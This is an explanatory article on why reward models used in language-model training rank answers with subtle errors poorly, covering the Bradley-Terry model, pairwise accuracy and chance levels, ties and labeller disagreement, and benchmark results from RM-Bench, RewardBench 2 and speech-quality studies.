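# Why reward models miss small errors: close comparisons and the ceiling on pairwise accuracy

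## How a reward model compares two answers

A reward model scores or ranks answers to a prompt. Developers use it to train another language model, called the policy, or to choose among the policy's answers. The most common kind of reward model reads a prompt and one answer and returns a single number, which is higher for a better answer. Developers use reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to most requests, but people can say which of two answers they prefer. A reward model learns from many such comparisons to score answers that no person has read.

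The best-known use of reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training stage behind chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. The policy writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers to one prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. The policy's parameters don't change. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, also lists filtering training data as a use.

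As a running example, suppose a user asks for a Python expression that sums the integers from 1 to n. One answer is `sum(range(1, n+1))`, which is correct. Another is `sum(range(1, n))`, which looks almost the same, but Python's `range` stops just before its second argument, so the sum leaves out n and is wrong for every positive n. For n = 5, the correct answer returns 15 and the off-by-one answer returns 10. A third answer, `print("Hello, world!")`, is unrelated to the request.

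### From labelled pairs to a score

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the first RewardBench, describes the usual way to collect training data, in which labellers see a prompt and two answers and pick the better one. Some projects also ask how strong the preference is, and others have labellers rank four or more answers at once. A language model or an automatic check can supply the label instead of a person. Each comparison is stored as a prompt with a chosen answer, the one labelled better, and a rejected answer, the one labelled worse. In the running example, the hello-world answer could be the rejected answer in one training pair, and the off-by-one answer could be the rejected answer in another. Both pairs have the same form, and neither records how bad the rejected answer is or where its mistake lies.

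The model itself usually begins as a copy of an existing language model. Developers remove the part that predicts the next word, or add to it, and put in a linear layer that outputs one number. What remains is to choose the parameters so that the numbers agree with the labels, and for this nearly everyone relies on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking competitors, such as sports teams, from the results of their matches. In reward modelling each answer is a competitor and each label is the result of a match. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B to the same prompt, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a labeller prefers A as

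P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The difference between the score of the chosen answer and the score of the rejected answer is the reward margin. Only this difference enters the formula. Adding 100 to every score changes no probability, so a score has no meaning alone, and the comparisons can fix the scores only up to a constant.

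Training then minimises a loss, a number that is large when the model's predictions fit the labels badly. For one pair the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

and the training procedure averages it over all pairs in the data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reward model gives the correct answer 3.1, the off-by-one answer 3.0 and the hello-world answer 1.1. The margin is 0.1 against the off-by-one answer and 2 against the hello-world answer. A margin of 0 would mean that the model scores the two answers equally.

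| Reward margin | Probability of preferring the chosen answer | Loss | Loss if the labels were swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |

Reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood by exactly the absolute difference in scores, as the last column illustrates. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), a study of language models as judges, uses this property in its analysis. Getting the order wrong adds 2 to the loss on a pair that the model separates by 2, but only 0.1 on a pair that it separates by 0.1. The loss never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing every pair's margin wider, though the push (the gradient of the loss) weakens as the margin grows.

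The meaning of a probability of 0.525 depends on where the randomness comes from. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to the formula. Every answer has a fixed true quality. Each labeller sees that quality plus a personal bias, and prefers the answer with the higher total. If the difference between a labeller's biases on the two answers follows a logistic distribution, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the share of labellers who prefer A. (A Gaussian distribution gives Thurstone's 1927 model instead.) Under these assumptions, a margin of 0.1 is a prediction that about 52 or 53 labellers in 100 would prefer the correct sum to the off-by-one sum. That is an odd prediction for a question of fact, because labellers who ran both expressions with n = 5 would all choose the one that returns 15.

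Reward modelling also differs from sport in how often each competitor is compared. Sun and his co-authors contrast it with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between the answers of competing language models. The site had compared 130 models more than 1.7 million times, over 26,000 comparisons per model on average, which is ample for estimating each model's strength. In reward-model training, a given answer typically appears in only one comparison, which is too few to estimate its strength, and the answers that the reward model must later score have appeared in none. The score therefore has to come from features of the text, which the network learns from many other pairs. This is how it can score an answer such as `sum(range(1, n))` even if that answer was never in a labelled comparison.

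### Scalar reward models and generative judges

The model described so far is a scalar reward model, which outputs one number per answer without writing out any reasoning. A generative judge is a language model that writes its verdict as text, often after reasoning in writing, and can also serve as a reward model. Some generative judges score one answer at a time, while others read both answers together and name the better one. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained both kinds and found that they learned to set out criteria, write a reference answer and recheck the answers for correctness. Such a judge could in principle work out that `range(1, 5)` ends at 4, whereas a scalar reward model has to register the missing `+1` within one pass through the network. When a judge reads two answers together, however, its verdict may depend on which comes first. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge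 with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) documented this position bias. Most of the judges it tested favoured the first answer, and only GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in more than 60% of cases. The bias persists in small judges. When Nandakishore (2026), in *CLM-as-a-Judge*, swapped the order of the answers, Qwen3-8B, a generative judge that answered without prior reasoning, changed its decision on 21.9% of items. A scalar reward model of similar size changed its decision on 0.2%. It scores each answer separately, so the order can hardly affect its decision.

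### Pairwise accuracy and chance

Researchers usually judge a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which it ranks the chosen answer above the rejected one. A scalar reward model gives each answer a score r, and it ranks a pair correctly when r(chosen) > r(rejected). Under the formula in *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), an exact tie counts as an error.

Pairwise accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin. With the invented scores above, the correct answer scores higher in both comparisons, and the narrow margin (3.1 to 3.0) counts as much as the wide one (3.1 to 1.1). If the model had scored the off-by-one answer 3.2 instead of 3.0, its accuracy on these two pairs would have fallen from 100% to 50%. Ignoring the size of the margin is reasonable for best-of-N sampling, which needs only the right order to pick the best answer. As Sun and colleagues stress,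 any transformation that preserves the order of the scores would leave the chosen answer unchanged.

Average accuracy over a test set can also hide poor performance on close comparisons. If the set has 90 pairs of the hello-world kind and 10 of the off-by-one kind, a reward model that gets the first 90 right and guesses on the other 10 will score about 95%.

An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing what guessing would score, which depends on the test format. With two answers, guessing is right half the time. For most prompts, RewardBench 2 shows the reward model one correct answer and three incorrect ones, so guessing is right 25% of the time. Malik and colleagues chose this format partly because a lower score for guessing leaves more room between a strong reward model and a guess. The task is also harder, because the correct answer must score higher than all three incorrect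 ones. Nandakishore tested the same scalar reward model both ways on RewardBench 2. Its accuracy was 95.0% when each incorrect answer was compared with the correct one separately, but 87.6% when it had to pick the correct answer out of four. If errors on the three comparisons were independent, the expected accuracy with four answers would be 0.95³, or about 86%.

A judge that reads both answers together may favor one because of where it appears, so this position bias requires a stricter measure of accuracy. The judge sees every pair in both orders and gets credit only if it is right both times. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) gives the formula for this order-consistent accuracy and describes testing in both orders as standard practice. A judge that guesses at random each time scores 25% on average, because it has a ½ chance of being right in each order. A judge that always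 picks the first answer scores 0%, because it is right in only one of the two orders for every pair.

| Test format | Fresh coin toss for each verdict | Always picks the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| One pair, one order, correct answer placed at random | 50% | 50% |
| One pair, both orders, results averaged | 50% | 50% |
| One pair, credit only if right in both orders | 25% | 0% |
| One correct answer among four, placed at random | 25% | 25% |

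A judge that always picks the first answer scores 50% when its results are averaged over the two orders, which can look respectable. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark that measures how much judges depend on the wording of their instructions, averages this way. An earlier version always put the correct answer first, and most judges received a perfect score on the benchmark's own measure solely because of that layout.

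A scalar reward model that assigns scores at random, but gives each answer the same score wherever it appears, is right in both orders or wrong in both. It therefore scores 50% even on the strict count, rather than 25%. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a set of 350 hard pairs, applies the strict count to generative judges and marks inconsistent verdicts as wrong. The paper treats 50% as random guessing throughout, and so describes GPT-4o, which scored 50.9% with a plain prompt, as no better than a guess. But a generative judge guessing at random would score near 25% on the strict count, so GPT-4o was well above chance, whereas a scalar reward model with the same score would have been at chance. One fine-tuned judge, PandaLM, scored 13.1%, which is lower than random guessing would give. A strong bias towards one position could produce that score, as could frequent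 ties, which JudgeBench also counts as wrong when they occur in both orders.

A single table can include scores with different chance levels. Whitehouse and colleagues report ordinary accuracy on RM-Bench and order-consistent accuracy on JudgeBench, following each benchmark's custom. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, scored 54.0% on RM-Bench, about 4 points above the chance level of 50%, and 32.3% on JudgeBench, about 7 points above the chance level of 25%. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which compared 21 judges over about 541,000 judgments, recommends correcting for chance by default because raw agreement overstated the judges' ability to discriminate by tens of percentage points. A simple correction is to divide a judge's margin above chance by the gap between chance and a perfect score. By this measure, 75% on single pairs and 62.5% on a choice among four are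 equal, because each is halfway between chance and 100%.

### The puzzle

Reward models are much less dependable at ranking the correct answer above `sum(range(1, n))` than above `print("Hello, world!")`. Yet the off-by-one answer gives the user the wrong sum for every positive n. When Lambert and colleagues tested more than 80 models on the first RewardBench, even small ones reached 100% on some groups of pairs, but on the harder groups the best scored around 75% and many were close to the 50% expected from guessing. An example from Liu and colleagues shows how little a decisive mistake can change a score. They compared two one-sentence accounts of Schrödinger's cat that differ by a single word: one correctly says that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and the other says quantum entanglement. A reward model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave the correct sentence 4.48 and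 the wrong one 4.47. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that margin is a 50.25% preference for the correct sentence.

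## What makes a comparison close

People call a comparison close when two answers have nearly the same wording, when they are about equally good, or when judges split over which is better. The two Schrödinger's cat sentences are close in the first sense because they differ by one word. A pair can be close in one sense but far apart in the others, and how a reward model should score it depends on which sense applies.

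Closeness in wording is the easiest to measure. Two added characters, `+1`, turn the off-by-one sum into the correct one. A scalar reward model, however, converts each answer into a vector, a long list of numbers, and its last layer computes the score from that vector. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measures the distance between the two answers' vectors, called the representation distance. Its example of a small distance is two coding solutions that are nearly identical except for a logical error that makes one of them useless. Its example of a large distance is a refusal and a compliant answer to a harmful request. On the first RewardBench, reasoning pairs had the smallest distances, while chat and safety pairs were much farther apart. The distance depends on the model as well as the pair, so a network that had learned where `range` stops could place the two sums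 far apart. Because the last layer is linear, the reward margin cannot exceed the representation distance multiplied by the length of that layer's weight vector.

Two answers are close in quality when one is only slightly better than the other, however any model or judge rates them. Tests can often establish the size of this gap for code, but for an essay it depends on what the reader wants.

A comparison is close in votes when judges divide almost evenly. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) treat each labeller as a random draw from everyone who uses the language, and aim to learn the share of that population who would prefer the first answer. They suggest telling labellers that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer.

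The Bradley-Terry model does not separate quality from votes. If a share p of labellers prefers answer A, solving the formula for the margin gives

r(A) − r(B) = log(p / (1 − p)).

An even vote corresponds to a margin of 0, a 75% vote to 1.10, and a unanimous vote to an infinite margin. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that the vote share under this model shows how small the score gap is. If every labeller ran the code, the off-by-one pair would therefore need as large a margin as the hello-world pair, even though its two answers are almost the same text.

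### Four test pairs

The table applies the three senses to four pairs. The first is the off-by-one pair, and the second adds a long explanation to the wrong answer. In the last pair, `sum(range(1, n+1))` and `n*(n+1)//2` return the same total for every positive n.

| Pair | Wording | Quality | Votes | Desired output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sum, off-by-one sum | Nearly identical | Far apart | Unanimous among people who run the code | Confident ranking |
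| Correct sum, off-by-one sum with a long explanation | Far apart | Far apart | Unanimous among people who run the code | Confident ranking |
| Two good essays | Far apart | Close | Split | Small margin |
| Two correct sums in different styles | Different | Equal | Mostly ties, if labellers may choose a tie | No preference |

The vote on the first pair depends on how carefully labellers check the two expressions. Labellers who only skim them might split evenly, which would make a large quality gap look small.

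A long explanation can mislead a reward model that favours length. Suppose the off-by-one answer came with a heading and three paragraphs on how `range` works. The code would still be wrong, but the two answers would no longer be close in wording, and the model could confidently rank the wrong one higher. Its accuracy on such pairs could fall below 50%. *RightDiff* (2026) describes RM-Bench, the benchmark that contains the Schrödinger's cat pair, as a test of both insensitivity to subtle differences in content and susceptibility to style.

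Real requests also produce pairs like the two essays. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study of why labellers disagree, gives the example of a user who asked for a refried-beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky". One answer begins with a mumbling pot and the other with singing skillets. The labellers' preferences depended on taste, so a large margin in either direction would misrepresent those preferences.

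Near-chance accuracy is a failure on the off-by-one pairs at one end of the table, but it is expected on the pairs of correct sums at the other. A reward model that scores 50% on 100 off-by-one pairs has ranked the wrong sum first 50 times, although a short test would have settled every case. When both sums are correct, a pairwise benchmark still has to label one of them as chosen. If a coin toss decides, every reward model that ranks the answers will average 50%. If people supplied the labels, a score of 80% would be suspicious, since the model would have learned some preference of theirs unrelated to correctness. The pair is a tie only on correctness, and someone who cares about speed may have a good reason to prefer the formula. Under RM-Bench's rule for ties, a reward model that gave both correct sums exactly the same score would have an accuracy of 0%.

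### Ties

RewardBench 2 scores ties differently, using a subset of 102 prompts that Malik and colleagues wrote to have several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers should be larger than the spread among the correct ones. For example, a model would pass both tests if it scored "red" 2.1, "green" 1.9 and a wrong answer 0.4, since the correct answers are 0.2 apart and the lower of them is 1.5 above the wrong one.

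Among the 21 leading models in the paper's results table, scores on this subset ran from 67.2 to 90.6. The model with the best overall average scored 81.2, behind several others, so a model that is good at picking the one correct answer doesn't necessarily treat equally good answers evenly. Other researchers sometimes leave the subset out. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops it because it doesn't fit that paper's evaluation setting, leaving 1,763 of the benchmark's 1,865 cases.

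Training data often lacks ties too. Liu, Pan and their co-authors report that the team behind Meta's Llama 3 models asked labellers to choose among four strengths of preference, then merged the top two and discarded "slightly better" and "marginally better". This removes the comparisons that labellers found closest. Liu and Pan's group proposes keeping ties instead, with a label of 0.5, for which the loss is lowest at a margin of zero. They found that including some ties improved the reward model when the number of training pairs was held fixed. According to *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024), if people regard some pairs as ties but labellers cannot say so, the learned scores misstate how strong the preferences are.

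The Bradley-Terry formula has no outcome for a tie. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) discusses two older extensions that reserve some probability for one, by Rao and Kupper and by Davidson. In Davidson's version, if d is the margin and ν sets how common ties are,

P(tie) = 2ν / (exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + 2ν).

With ν = 1, two equal answers tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. At a margin of 2, the chance of a tie falls to 39%. But using a single ν for the whole data set gives every evenly matched pair the same chance of a tie. The model would predict as many ties for two essays that divide readers evenly as for the two correct sums, which nearly everyone would call equal.

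### Reward margins when labellers split

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models distinguish pairs on which labellers agree from pairs on which they split. They used individual votes from two data sets previously released with only combined labels. In MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs, four labellers judged each pair as a tie, a slight preference or a significant preference. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five labellers rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the differences in ratings. They counted a pair as split if labellers preferred different answers and at least one of those preferences was more than slight. By this definition, labellers split on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

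The researchers trained Bradley-Terry reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using either the majority vote as the label or every vote as a separate training example. On held-out pairs, they recorded the probability that each model assigned to the answer it scored higher, which is never below 0.5.

| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority vote | MultiPref, every vote | HelpSteer2, majority vote | HelpSteer2, every vote |
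|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labellers agreed | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most labellers declared a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Labellers split | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Split, with significant preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

In the first column, the probabilities correspond to margins of about 1.30 for agreed pairs, 1.37 for split pairs and 0.68 for ties. The models were less decisive when most people saw two answers as equal, but little or no less decisive when people took opposite sides. Training on every vote lowered all the figures but didn't change this pattern. The groups are small (127 agreed and 178 split pairs in MultiPref), so the slightly higher figure for split pairs in MultiPref means little. In HelpSteer2, the figure for split pairs was slightly lower than for agreed pairs.

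The study also tested whether a small margin could identify a split pair. It used AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly drawn split pair has a smaller margin than a randomly drawn agreed pair, so guessing gives 0.5. The Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, so the size of their margins did not help identify split pairs. Generative judging also failed to separate the two groups. On MultiPref, a language model with a standard judging prompt named a winner in 73.8% of split pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones.

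Later work qualifies these 2024 results. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that Bradley-Terry models trained on the share of votes for each answer gave smaller margins than those trained on majority labels. They conclude that a Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the margin. That fits the lower figures in the "every vote" columns above, but a general fall in margins does not show that the model can predict which unseen pairs will divide people.

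Reward models that output a range of scores do somewhat better. Zhang and colleagues trained one that predicts a mean and a variance for each answer. It reached an AUROC of 0.615 on MultiPref with almost the same accuracy as the ordinary model. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built a model that draws many possible scores for each answer. On HelpSteer2, these scores fell into separate clusters for 37.6% of answers whose helpfulness ratings differed by at most one point, and for 63.2% of answers that had received both low and high ratings. Separate clusters were more common when raters disagreed strongly, as they should be, but the 37.6% rate means many false alarms.

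Even when a reward model estimates a variance for each answer, votes are not always enough to determine why people are divided. Suppose each answer's quality, as people perceive it, follows a bell curve. The share who prefer A is then the normal cumulative distribution function of the gap between the two means divided by their combined spread. A gap of 0.2 with a combined spread of 0.8 gives A about 60% of the votes, and so does a gap of 2 with a spread of 8. Fang and colleagues prove that pairwise votes alone cannot determine the scale of the gap and spread, so they add labels for whether each answer is above a low standard of quality and whether it is above a high one.

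### Removable error and unpredictable disagreement

Statisticians distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a model's lack of knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from irreducible randomness in the data. *RewardUQ* (2026) applies this distinction to preference labels. A reward model that ranks the off-by-one sum above the correct one makes an epistemic error, which a better model could avoid because the prompt and the two answers contain everything needed to get the order right. Disagreement between readers is aleatoric. If 60% prefer one essay and 40% the other, a model that always sides with the majority will still disagree with 40 of every 100 votes. No model that sees only the text can do better, because nothing in the text shows which reader is voting.

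Votes alone do not show which kind of uncertainty is present. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews work that attributes disagreement to ambiguous requests, differing interpretations and differing values rather than to faulty measurement. Zhang and colleagues' hand-coded samples mostly support this. Length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% of those in HelpSteer2, and unclear requests contributed to about a fifth in each. But errors in the answers contributed to 14% and 24%, and the researchers note that labellers can find errors hard to detect. Wang and colleagues found that correctness ratings in HelpSteer2 differed by at least two points for 42.0% of answers, nearly as many as the 43.5% for helpfulness. Some of that disagreement would presumably disappear if labellers checked the answers more carefully.

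Whether uncertainty is irreducible therefore depends on the labels. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) simulates aleatoric uncertainty by reversing the labels of some training pairs. If labellers who skimmed the code had reversed one in ten off-by-one labels at random, no reward model could predict which labels were reversed, and a perfect model would agree with only 90% of the labels. Having labellers run both expressions would remove that limit, but running code can't settle which of the two essays is better.

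## Measured accuracy on answers that differ in a detail

For most pairs in RM-Bench, which Liu and colleagues published in 2024, a fact or a test run settles which answer is better, so differences in taste can't explain a reward model's mistakes. Earlier benchmarks often took the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could do well by recognising the strong model's style. In RM-Bench, GPT-4o wrote both answers in most pairs.

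### How RM-Bench builds its pairs

The benchmark covers chat, code, maths and safety, and how much the two answers differ varies considerably by domain. For chat, GPT-4o answered factual questions and then inserted errors into its own answers. The prompt for inserting errors contained 23 worked examples, such as a statement about the Amazon rainforest with Peru changed to Mexico. Human annotators checked that the original answer was correct and the altered one was not.

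For each code and maths pair, GPT-4o answered the same problem several times, and the researchers checked the attempts against unit tests or a known solution and kept one right and one wrong. One prompt asks for a function that rounds to the nearest integer and rounds halves away from zero, so 14.5 should become 15. The wrong attempt calls Python's built-in `round`, which turns 14.5 into 14, and its longer version falsely claims that `round` behaves as the prompt requires. This is a near-miss error, since the function fails only on some inputs that end in .5. But the correct attempt has a different structure, so changing one line would not turn one answer into the other.

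The two answers in a safety pair differ much more. For requests that only sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, the rejected answer is a needless refusal. For harmful requests, the chosen answer is a refusal from GPT-4o and the rejected answer comes from an uncensored Llama model. These pairs are an exception to the rule that both answers come from the same model.

The paper's statistics table lists 1,327 prompts: 129 for chat, 228 for code, 529 for maths and 441 for safety. However, its text gives 183 chat prompts, and the published chat scores fit that number. Each answer comes in three styles. GPT-4o's original is detailed and uses Markdown, the markup for headings, bold type and lists. GPT-4o then removed the Markdown to make a plain detailed version, and summarised that to make a concise one. Pairing each version of the chosen answer with each version of the rejected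 one gives nine comparisons per prompt.

| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen: concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Chosen: detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Chosen: detailed, Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Normal accuracy is the average over the three cells in which both answers have the same style. In the Easy cells the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in the Hard cells the wrong answer does.

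The Schrödinger's cat sentences illustrate the effect of style. The correct sentence scored 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. A third version, which kept the error and added a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, scored 4.66. The extra clause raised the score by 0.19, while the factual error had lowered it by 0.01. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores give the correct sentence a 45.5% chance of being preferred over the longer wrong one.

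### RM-Bench results

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar reward model from 2024, had the highest average of the 36 models in the full results. The safety row below averages the scores on the two kinds of safety prompt.

| Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7 | 80.0 | 33.9 | 69.5 |
| Maths | 87.6 | 65.9 | 28.4 | 60.6 |
| Code | 75.9 | 56.9 | 30.7 | 54.5 |
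| Safety | 97.7 | 96.1 | 93.4 | 95.7 |
| All four | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |

The model's overall Hard score of 46.6% is close to chance only because it averages domains where accuracy was far from 50%. The model was right on 93.4% of the Hard safety comparisons and on only about 31% of the others. A reward model that couldn't detect the error and had no preference about style would score 50% in every column. One that ignored content and always chose the more elaborate answer would score 100% on Easy, 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard. A reward model trained on 2023 votes from Chatbot Arena came close to that pattern on code, with 83.9%, 50.6% and 15.5%.

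Hard accuracy mixes two abilities, noticing the error and not being swayed by style. A high Hard score can also come from a preference for short, plain answers, which helps in the Hard cells whether or not the model notices any errors. One model in the results scored 69.6% on Hard and only 53.6% on Easy, which suggests such a preference.

Normal accuracy is the better guide to small errors, though the paired answers don't match perfectly in style. In chat, the detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the detailed correct ones 351. On code, Normal accuracy ranged from 48.1% to 60.5% across all 36 models, and 27 of them were within five points of 50%. With 228 prompts, random guessing would usually score within four to seven points of 50%, depending on how much a model's results agree across the three styles, so most of these scores are hard to tell from guessing.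 The highest-scoring model, Nvidia's very large Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, was clearly better than chance but still ranked about two in five pairs wrongly.

The other domains were less uniform. The reward model internlm2-7b-reward led on maths with 71.6% but scored exactly 50.0% on code. The best model on chat reached 82.7%, even though the concise chat answers can differ by a single word, while the code answers are written separately. So similar wording can't be the whole explanation. A reward model must also be able to detect the particular mistake, and a mistake about the cat illustrating superposition may be easier to detect than one about what `round` does with 14.5. The comparison is imperfect because the domains differ in both subject and how the answers were constructed.

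Scoring correctness on its own did not help much. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward gives each answer one score for correctness and another for verbosity, and Liu and colleagues plotted the two against each other. Chosen and rejected answers formed separate groups only in the safety domain. They overlapped heavily in maths and code, so the problem is partly in the correctness score itself and not only in how a single score combines correctness with style.

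The researchers also compared scalar reward models with models trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a policy on labelled pairs without a separate reward model. An answer's score then reflects how much more probable it is under the trained policy than under the original model. For each of four preference data sets, the DPO model had a higher RM-Bench average than the scalar model, by 2.0 to 5.3 points. This advantage disappeared when the researchers left the original model's probabilities out of the score. The four DPO models still had trouble with code, scoring between 48.8% and 54.5% when the answers' styles matched.

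### RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 (2025) covers a wider range of errors and includes more wrong answers per prompt. About 70% of its prompts come from real conversations that had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. Random guessing scores 25% on every subset except Ties. The table gives Malik and colleagues' results for the 2024 Skywork model, its 2025 successor and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a generative judge from Google.

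| Subset | Prompts | Fault in the wrong answers | Skywork (2024) | Skywork-V2 (2025) | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | A false statement | 69.9 | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | A broken constraint | 42.5 | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Maths | 183 | A wrong result | 62.8 | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | Help with a request that calls for refusal | 93.3 | 96.7 | 88.1 |
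| Focus | 495 | An answer to a different question | 96.2 | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 102 | A wrong answer among several right ones | 74.1 | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | | | 73.1 | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The precise instruction following test comes closest to comparing answers that differ in one decisive detail. The researchers added a constraint to an ordinary request, such as answering without the letter u, and used software to check whether each answer obeyed it. The same language model wrote all four answers to a prompt, so their general quality is similar. One prompt asks for the root meaning of "politics" with an emoji at the end of every sentence, and a wrong answer gives a sound explanation but puts an emoji only at the very end. The 2024 Skywork model picked the right answer 42.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

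Focus succeeds Chat-Hard, a group of pairs in the first RewardBench. To make a wrong answer, the researchers had a language model alter the user's request slightly and then answer the altered version. For instance, when the user asks for the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, a wrong answer covers the environmental effects of the bombings. These wrong answers can be fluent and close in subject, but the better reward models now rarely score them above the correct ones.

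Spotting off-topic answers and spotting false statements are fairly separate skills. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two different collections of preference pairs. The model trained on the Skywork collection scored 92.3% on Focus and 62.5% on Factuality, while the one trained on the Tulu collection scored 76.2% and 75.4%. In maths, the starting model mattered more. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which is strong in maths, reached 71.6%, ahead of a reward model built on a Llama model ten times larger. These results fit the pattern in RM-Bench, where a reward model could be good at detecting one kind of error and useless at detecting another.

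Malik and colleagues tested generative judges in two ways and reported each judge's better result. In one, the judge saw all four answers and picked the best. In the other, it rated each answer separately from 1 to 10. The ratings were often too coarse to separate the answers, because judges tended to give several of the four the same number.

#### The drop of 20 points

Leading reward models score 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench, partly because the format changed from pairs to a choice among four answers. One of the models that Malik and colleagues trained scored 88.9% on the first benchmark and 72.6% on the second. If errors were independent, 88.9% on pairs would become about 70% on a choice among four (0.889³), even if the pairs were no harder, because the correct answer must beat three others. Real errors tend to coincide, which makes the expected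 loss smaller, so some of the drop probably reflects harder material. But the full 20 points overstates how much harder the individual comparisons became.

Overfitting may have contributed. Scores on the two benchmarks agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for the researchers' own. The researchers saw this as a possible sign that those developers had tuned their models to the first version of the benchmark.

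#### Natural and induced errors

Some wrong answers in the Factuality subset contain mistakes that language models made while trying to answer correctly. For others, the researchers told the model to make subtle factual errors. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked the answers, and the researchers discarded about 30% of the items because the two models disagreed.

Malik and colleagues then built three versions of the subset, with only natural errors, only induced errors, and both. The version with only natural errors was the hardest for reward models. Malik and colleagues conclude that reward models are good at detecting errors that a model has made on purpose. The paper ranks the versions by difficulty but doesn't report accuracies for them, so the size of the effect is unknown.

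An example in the paper suggests one reason. A question about the differences between Test and one-day cricket has a wrong answer that mentions a "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes. A planted error may sound odd, as this one does, whereas a natural error is by definition something a language model treated as plausible. A reward model that starts as a copy of a similar language model may treat it as plausible too. If so, accuracy on planted errors overstates how well reward models catch the mistakes that policies make.

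### Accuracy as the quality gap narrows

Neither benchmark records how much worse the rejected answer is. Speech research can measure this by comparing mean opinion scores. A recording's score is the average of listeners' ratings on a fixed scale, usually from 1 to 5. *From Scores to Preferences* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) converts six collections of these ratings into pairs, with the higher-scoring recording as the chosen one. The recordings include synthetic voices, singing, distorted calls and speech with background noise. The quality gap is the difference between the two scores, and in most test pairs it is below 1.5 points.

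Their best reward model, a scalar model with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, ranked 80.0% of the 9,240 test pairs correctly. The researchers then sorted the pairs in each collection by quality gap, divided them into groups of equal size and counted the errors in each group. Even the best model misranked at least 40% of the pairs in the groups with the smallest gaps. Error rates fell markedly as the gap widened, so accuracy would be well above 80% for the widest gaps.

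The study gives exact accuracies for some of its generative judges on pairs no more than half a point apart. Each judge took both recordings as input, wrote an assessment and scored the recordings. GRPO and DAPO are the reinforcement learning algorithms used to train the judges. The last column is for judges trained with an extra reward for ranking close pairs correctly.

| Collection and training | All pairs | Gap of 0.5 or less | Gap of 0.5 or less, extra reward for close pairs |
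|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Mandarin speech, GRPO | 78.1 | 57.4 | 60.7 |
| Collection held out of training, GRPO | 73.1 | 57.2 | 58.9 |
| English synthetic speech, DAPO | 82.6 | 62.8 | 65.1 |
| Collection held out of training, DAPO | 73.1 | 57.5 | 59.4 |

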